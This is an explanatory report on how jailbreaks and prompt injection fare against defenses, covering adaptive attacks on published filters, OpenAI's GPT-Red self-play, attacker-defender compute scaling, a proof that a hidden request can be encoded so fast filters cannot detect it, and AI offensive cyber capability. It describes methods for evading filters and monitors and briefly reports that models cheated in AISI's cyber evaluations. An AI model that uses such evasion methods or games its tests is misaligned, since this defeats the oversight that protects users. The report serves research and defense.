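Closed models also differ widely in how much it costs to jailbreak them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An automated toolkit combined known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI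 estimated that finding one for either model this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices apply to an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's toolkit. AISI's experts did break GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also withheld some known attacks from the test. The difference in price still matters to an attacker who can choose between models. If Grok 4.5 can answer the attacker's questions well enough, the stronger filters on Claude Fable 5 only lead the attacker to use Grok 4.5 instead.

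## How defenses fare when attackers adapt and both sides add compute

Developers often test a defense on a published list of jailbreaks or prompt injections. These attacks are already known, and developers may have used them to build the defense. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the 500 attacks on a list would have an attack success rate of 0% on that list, but changing one word in each attack would defeat it. Real filters learn patterns instead of storing copies, but testing on a fixed list can't measure how well those patterns catch new attacks.

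*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a ready-made attack with an attacker model trained against its target. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works through tasks such as online banking while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The ready-made attack never succeeded against Terra, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The attacker model, which had been trained against Terra on a different benchmark, succeeded in 29.9% of the test cases within ten attempts.

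Image classifiers were easier to test than language models. Researchers could limit the change to each pixel, count the wrong labels and follow the gradient toward the worst permitted change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that language models lack these advantages because attackers can write any text, people disagree about which answers are harmful, and gradients are a poor guide when words can't change by tiny amounts. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

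### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All their attacks follow the same loop: propose some texts, score how well each one works, keep the best and use them to propose new ones. They tried four ways of running it:

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would help.
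- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
- Search methods have a language model write variations on the best attacks so far.
- People try their own ideas. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack method they expected to work best and gave it plenty of computation. The table shows the best result from an automated attack for 11 of the defenses.

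| Defense | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompts that stress the user's own task | Above 95% |
| RPO | An optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training on prepared attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on prepared attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
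| MELON | Hidden second run | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. The attack got past it every time and made the model do a different task from the one the user had set.

The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, text planted by an attacker is probably responsible. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the check secret therefore stopped about one in five attacks that would otherwise have worked.

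People did even better than the algorithms. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the competitors found a working attack every time, while the automated search found one 69% of the time. This compares many people's combined efforts with a single method, but a company has to expect many attackers too.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, but did not study how few resources that would take. Their search method also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which real attackers often can't see. The researchers acknowledge that filters can still stop careless or unskilled attackers. But the results contradict most of what was originally claimed for the defenses. In an independent study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues likewise got past all eight defenses they tested, with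 success rates above 50%.

### How much later attempts add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and can change its approach, while the defender handles each attempt with no memory of the others. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, depending on the models, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

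Repetition alone could account for much of this increase. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) separated the effect of learning from that of repetition by comparing two attackers given the same number of attempts. One made each attempt independently, while the other made them in sequence and could see the results of earlier ones. Both did better with more attempts, but the attacker that could learn from its failures succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

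Testing with a single attacking model also misses weaknesses. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Averages hide weaknesses in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the rates were 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. A company that chose Opus for its lower average might be using it for the kind of task where it is weaker.

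### Training on an automated attacker's discoveries

Developers can run the same kind of search against their own models and train on what it finds. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that staff can fix them before anyone exploits them. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as writing that prompt injection is nonetheless "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

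In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a much larger effort. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it into GPT-Red, a specialist in prompt injection and jailbreaks, by having it compete against other models that were learning to resist it. For prompt injection, each round of this self-play works roughly as follows:

1. The system interrupts an AI agent at work and lets the attacker change one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a web page.
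2. The attacker tries different versions on the agent and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the agent does what the attack demands. The agent earns one for resisting and completing its original task.
5. Training adjusts both models.

As the agents improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and the attacker had to find new ones. With only one opponent, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many opponents. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest published safety training run of its kind.

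OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2. From GPT-5.3 onward, each model resisted GPT-Red better than the one before, and GPT-Red's average success rate fell below 4% against GPT-5.6. On several sets of attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% on the best set. After the researchers corrected a grading error, the results showed that it also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition.

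The 4% figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against an attacker whose attacks it had trained on. Yin and colleagues used a different attacker, based on an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6, every attempt failed, so it had no successes to learn from. It did much better after they first trained it against weaker models. The table shows its results on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt injection cases. The attacker had trained against the first two models in the table but had never encountered the others.

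| Target | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |

The two studies used different tasks and settings, so the table doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure. It shows that a model can resist one strong attacker and still be vulnerable to a much smaller one that has learned other techniques. The attacks also carried over to GPT-6 Luna, from the next generation of OpenAI's models, where they worked about as well as on Terra.

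Terra's 45.0% is well below the 87% that ten attempts would give if every case were equally vulnerable, so here too some cases are much more vulnerable than others.

Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The attacker then reached 73.9% on version 1.3, which it had not trained against and which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection. Developers can also train their models on such attacks, but attackers may have moved on to the next version by then.

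### What happens when both sides double their compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the compute used by attackers and defenders. The researchers tested two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), mostly on simple classification tasks such as recognizing spam. The attacks added a short string of text that an algorithm had chosen to make the model answer wrongly. The researchers defended the models by repeatedly generating new attacks and training the models on them.

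This training worked quickly. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. But attackers could also spend more. For one model size, the relationship is roughly

A = c × D^b,

where D is the computation the defender spends on adversarial training and A is what the attacker then needs for a success rate of 2%. If b is 1, doubling D forces the attacker to double A as well. For Pythia on the spam task, b was below 1 at every model size. With b = 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would gain.

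In tests by Howe and colleagues, larger models took more computation to train to a given level of robustness, but they also took more to attack, and on balance the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a model would eventually take more computation than defending it. No model in the study had reached that point, and today's leading models are much larger than any of those tested.

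Without adversarial training, larger models were not always harder to attack. On the spam task, one Pythia model was easier to attack than another, even though it was more than 50 times as large. Adversarial training protected poorly against attacks unlike those used in training. The researchers trained models on attacks that put the harmful string at the end of the text. When the string came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, but when it came at the beginning, no model reliably did.

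b also doesn't measure how often each side has to spend compute. A developer spends compute on training once and protects every user, while the main attack in this study needed a new calculation for each input. This favors the defender unless the attacker finds a universal attack.

### How much the attacker's ability matters

A better model can be both a better attacker and a harder target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. They removed the refusal training from the attackers so that all would cooperate. For each pair, they took the best of four jailbreak methods and measured the share of 50 harmful requests that the target answered within 25 attempts.

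They measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. If logit(x) stands for ln(x/(1 − x)), the typical target follows

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79.

When both models have the same score, the formula predicts success on 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 80%, it predicts 4%, and if the scores are reversed, it predicts 83%. A company's model can therefore become easier to jailbreak without changing. For example, if attackers with a model that scores 50% download one that scores 80%, their predicted success rate against a target that scores 80% rises from 4% to 31%.

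Four early Llama models, three from Llama 2 and one from Llama 3, were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues think heavier safety training is the reason, although Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Attackers far weaker than their targets also sometimes did better than the formula predicts. When the two logits differed by more than 3.5, success rates were as high as 20%, where the formula gives about 0.1% or less.

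The trend suggests that people will find it harder to jailbreak models more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues assigned a human attacker an exam score of 89.8% and predicted steadily lower success against future models. However, an exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at manipulation, and people can share discoveries and use AI tools. In the public competition that AISI reported on, capability explained less than 10% of the differences in models' resistance. The study by Panfilov and colleagues included some models with only about a billion parameters, so it probably covered a wider range, which makes a trend easier to see.

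Special training can also make a weak model a strong attacker. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their formula might not cover this case. The 4-billion-parameter attacker in the study by Yin and colleagues appears to be an example.

### Longer reasoning as a defense

A defender can also use more computation each time the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering, without training them on the attacks or telling them what to expect.

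On tasks with clear rules, such as solving a sum while ignoring planted text, attack success usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests, a little extra reasoning initially helped attacks, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers could compensate for longer reasoning by making more attempts or writing longer prompts. The results were plotted for each task and not reduced to a single slope.

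Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

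The highest level roughly doubled the attacker's work compared with the lowest. The effect of the levels in between is less clear, since the attacker needed about the same number of attempts at levels 2 to 4, and the success rate of prompts from other levels hardly changed after level 3. Each of those success rates is based on only 80 prompts.

More reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker asked to obtain information about a harmful subject could often rewrite the request so that a helpful answer no longer clearly broke any rule. Attackers could also try to make the model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

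Later research confirmed the benefit but found further limits. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open-weight models also became more robust when they reasoned longer, but became less robust if an attacker could access their reasoning. A model that refuses to reveal a password in its answer might still write it down while thinking, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that longer reasoning adds the most protection to models that are already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training, so it works better as a supplement to such training than as a replacement.

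### A mathematical limit on fast filters

All these measurements depend on which attacks and defenses researchers tried. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from innocent ones. The proof applies to filters that let ordinary prompts through and can study how the model behaves but can't look inside it.

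The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message from everyone until they have done a set amount of computation. The sender chooses two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n, another number r and a count t. The key to the message is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. Using more computers shouldn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. The sender can take a shortcut by computing e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n, which takes few steps even if t is enormous.

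The shortcut works in a small example with p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Here n = 55 and e = 1,024 mod 40 = 24, so the key is 2^24 mod 55 = 16. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 55 gives the same answer. In practice the primes have hundreds of digits.

Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent text:

1. The attacker locks the request with the key. With some additional mathematics, the puzzle and the locked request together look like random bits.
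2. A simple language model writes an innocent text. Such models normally choose each word partly at random, but here the attacker's bits replace the random choices. Since the bits look random, the text looks like any other that the model might write.
3. The filter receives the text. It would have to solve the puzzle to discover the request, and it doesn't have time.
4. The target model works back from the text to the bits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

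If a fast filter could reject these texts more often than ordinary ones, it would be detecting something about the key in less time than the puzzle requires, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure. Cryptographers haven't proved that assumption, but they have relied on similar ones for decades. Quantum computers could break this puzzle, but researchers have proposed others that might withstand them.

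The proof depends on a target model built to decode such texts. It shows that a fast filter can't protect every possible model, but leaves open whether one could protect the models that companies sell. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that experts had considered mostly theoretical. AISI notes that attackers can use a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't interpret, which is a less extreme version of the same problem.

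The researchers also prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't recognize the harmful prompts unless it can break standard cryptography. The same is true if the model has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the model can decrypt. Both results require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

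Filtering the answers doesn't always solve the problem either. Ball and colleagues construct answers that have harmful consequences but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. For instance, a business plan could exclude certain customers in a way that nobody notices until the company carries it out. Filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on face a related limit.

### What defenders can still do

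The limit on filtering answers matters only when harm is hard to recognize. If a hidden request produces readable instructions for making a weapon, a filter that checks the answer can still block them, as the Constitutional Classifiers try to do. A developer can also use a probe to look inside the model. The proof doesn't apply to probes, because it covers only filters outside the model, but no theorem guarantees that a probe will find the hidden request.

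Developers could also give the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt this would be worthwhile, because a developer who trusted such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model. They conclude that the ability to judge harm must be part of the model itself.

An imperfect filter can also be useful. If it cuts the success rate of attacks from 50% to 0.5%, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts per success on average. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only whether a filter can catch every harmful prompt. The benefit lasts only until attackers adapt, so a developer has to keep testing the filter against new attacks.

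Limiting what a system can do reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed. If the owner had set each item's minimum price at its purchase cost, the same attack could not have made the machine sell at a loss.

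## How one AI skill finds software flaws for both sides

Language models can also attack and defend ordinary software, such as browsers and the programs that run banks and hospitals. An AI agent searches a program for flaws by reading some code, guessing what could fail, testing the guess, recording the result and moving on to the next guess.

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters and then copies in whatever the user types. The agent notices that this part of the code never checks the length and guesses that a longer name would spill into neighboring memory. To test this, it runs a copy of the program on an isolated machine and enters a name of 500 characters. The program crashes, which confirms the flaw. If another part of the code had checked the length earlier and rejected the name, the agent would have dropped the guess.

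Both sides need this work, and their tasks differ only after the agent has confirmed the flaw. The defender has to change the code so that it handles names of any length safely. The attacker has to turn a crash, which only stops the program, into control of the machine, and get past the protections that modern operating systems add. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which both sides need, from exploit development, which is the attacker's next step. BountyBench, a benchmark built on real software, likewise has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws.

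Exploits are also useful to defenders, because a report that comes with a working exploit needs little further proof. Suppose an engineer takes an hour to check each report. Confirming one real flaw then takes ten hours on average if one report in ten is real, but only 75 minutes if eight in ten are. Epoch AI thinks Claude Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is so good at producing exploits.

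### Where the skill came from

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. The model also combined several flaws into longer attacks. Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The model also improved in many other areas, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

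This account fits the loop described above, since an engineer who tracks down an accidental bug goes through the same steps. It could also explain why the skill seemed to arrive suddenly, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps, as they do for a jailbreak that has to answer 40 questions correctly. If the success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right rises from about 12% to about 67%. The effect is weaker for real agents, which can notice a mistake and go back.

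*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers a different explanation from Anthropic's. It suggests that neither a research breakthrough nor larger-scale pretraining was the main cause, and that Mythos was probably the first model to get explicit and serious reinforcement learning for such skills. This is a guess, and outsiders can't check it against the training data. The two explanations may also be hard to separate, because training a model to reproduce and fix a crash is ordinary software work but also teaches most of the loop for finding flaws.

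The open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. KrASIA reported that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The benchmark tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a flaw it is told about, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

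Z.ai, which did not set out to make a dedicated cybersecurity model, says the skill was "emergent" and appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning in longer and more varied software projects. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the skill developed faster than the company expected and improved most in the later stages of exploitation. The model started from a lower level in those stages and is still better at finding and verifying flaws.

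Other developers do train for security directly. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at Alibaba, describes a language model trained on specially generated cybersecurity data at every stage from continued pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the example of GLM-5.3 suggests that a company can't keep security skills out of a strong coding model just by leaving out dedicated security training.

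### How long a task an agent can finish alone

The UK institute AISI tracks this skill with a measure called the time horizon. AISI tests models on many cyber tasks, estimates how long a human expert would need for each, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

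If the horizon is H now and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

H × 2^(t/T).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it reduced the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A model that starts at 16-minute tasks would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

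Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, but AISI's tasks were too easy to measure how wide. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI also couldn't tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

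These figures measure how long tasks take humans, and models can be much faster. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The token limit has a larger effect. AISI keeps it low to compare old and new models, but newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates their progress. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a model that completes a task hasn't always done so in the intended way.

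Separate measurements agree on the general pace. AISI calculates that time horizons on software tasks, as measured by the research nonprofit METR, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. These groups used different tasks, and Lyptus based its horizons on a 50% success rate, so their horizons in hours are not comparable with AISI's.

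### Attacks on simulated networks

Most tasks in these sets test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to combine many skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The paper also found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

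AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on a multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes an early version, which was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's May figures are for the stronger version that Anthropic had given to selected organizations on April 7. That version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

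The difference between three and six successes is weak evidence of a real improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are stronger evidence. Cooling Tower simulates a network with industrial equipment, and no earlier model had completed it. The early version got stuck in the network's office computers, but the released version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

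Both ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and neither penalizes a model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder, so that range could measure little further improvement.

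On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* presented results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that AISI had spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. An agent started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems.

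| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, released version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, released version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

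After twelve successes in twelve runs, a true success rate below about 78% is unlikely, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models applied the same loop of guessing and testing to a whole network, forming hypotheses about its defenses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

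Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reservations. Automated protection ran on the computers, but neither people nor AI responded to intrusions. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. That mistake may have made the attack much easier, but it can't easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results measure their capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do.

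GPT-6 Astra also outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular that tests models on real software and hardware products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

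### How special Mythos Preview was

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to it, some experts thought the company was exaggerating. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Others pointed to GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest individual tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. But AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on its expert-level tasks, so it isn't clear from these scores which model was better.

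In its review, Epoch AI assessed exploiting flaws separately from finding them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who said the two models were equal may have been right about the version they had seen. Several older benchmarks also made the difference hard to see because models had almost reached the maximum score. If faulty questions limit scores to 95%, a model that scores 93% and a far stronger one that scores 95% look nearly the same.

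Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws than earlier models, because no public benchmark was still hard enough. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose sharply after the model's release, but the number of flaws found depends on both the model and the money spent on the search. Suppose an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 spent. If the next model is no better but the budget rises from $100,000 to $1 million, the count can rise from 100 to as many as 1,000. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so some of the rise in reports could have come from increased spending.

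The partners had mixed experiences. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers, but said it found no entirely new types of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

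AISLE's claim concerns recognizing flaws that Anthropic had already found, which is easier than finding new ones. A small model may look excellent when shown only the flawed function, but if it scans a whole program and wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 sound functions, someone has to check about 1,000 false alarms. A model that can test each flagged function by trying to build an exploit would save most of that work.

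Epoch AI still takes the claim seriously, because many defenders can search in parallel and cheap models make that affordable. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged how serious each flaw was.

Any lead Mythos Preview had was brief. On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from Irregular that requires carrying out an attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Its June successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 36.7%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 59%.

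### Attack and defense on the same machine

Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index explicitly tests defense. It tests whether a model can read threat reports and write rules that would detect those threats. The other benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can attack, so they can't show whether the same model is better at attack or defense.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared attack and defense directly in a contest of 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran two agents on Claude Sonnet 4, one to repair its own machine and one to break into the other team's. A match lasted 15 minutes, and the contest platform checked whether the services on each machine still worked. With two teams per match, there were 46 results for each role.

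| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other machine | 28.3% |
| The defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It repaired a flaw and all services stayed up | 23.9% |
| It did both, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

The defenders had a clear lead when any repair counted, but that lead disappeared when they also had to keep their services running. Of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw, only 11 kept everything available throughout. The defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

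Balassone and colleagues present the result as evidence against the view that AI inherently favors attackers, but the evidence is fairly weak. The gap between 28.3% and 23.9% is not statistically significant, though this doesn't mean that the two sides were equal. With so few matches, the true difference could be anything from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'.

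The rules also helped each side in different ways. Defenders started with full control of their machines, while attackers had only a network address. A defender who fixed one of several flaws got credit for a repair, even though an intruder could still get in through the others. Fifteen minutes is very little time for an attack with several stages, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect agents that got stuck. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Alias Robotics, whose agent software the contest used.

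The choice of model also matters, because Claude Sonnet 4 came out almost a year before Mythos Preview, and nobody knows whether newer models have improved more at breaking into software or at fixing flaws without damaging the rest of it.

### Why exploits are easier to check than repairs

In the contest, a break-in counted if the attacker could run commands on the other machine. Judging a defense required evidence of a repair, repeated checks of every service, and a record of whether anyone got in. Wherever a computer has to grade the work, a defense takes more evidence to judge than an attack.

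An exploit makes a claim about one case. It asserts that

there is an input x for which the program does something forbidden,

and a computer can check this by running the program on x. A complete repair makes two claims about every case:

- For all inputs x, the new program does nothing forbidden.
- For all legitimate inputs x, the new program still does what it should.

Except for small programs or simple properties, no computer can try every input. Testers run a sample and hope that it is good enough.

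In the example with the 100-character name, two flawed repairs would pass a test that only retries the original exploit. One rejects every name longer than 30 characters, so some customers can't enter their names. The other checks the length on the registration page but leaves the same mistake in the code for changing a name later.

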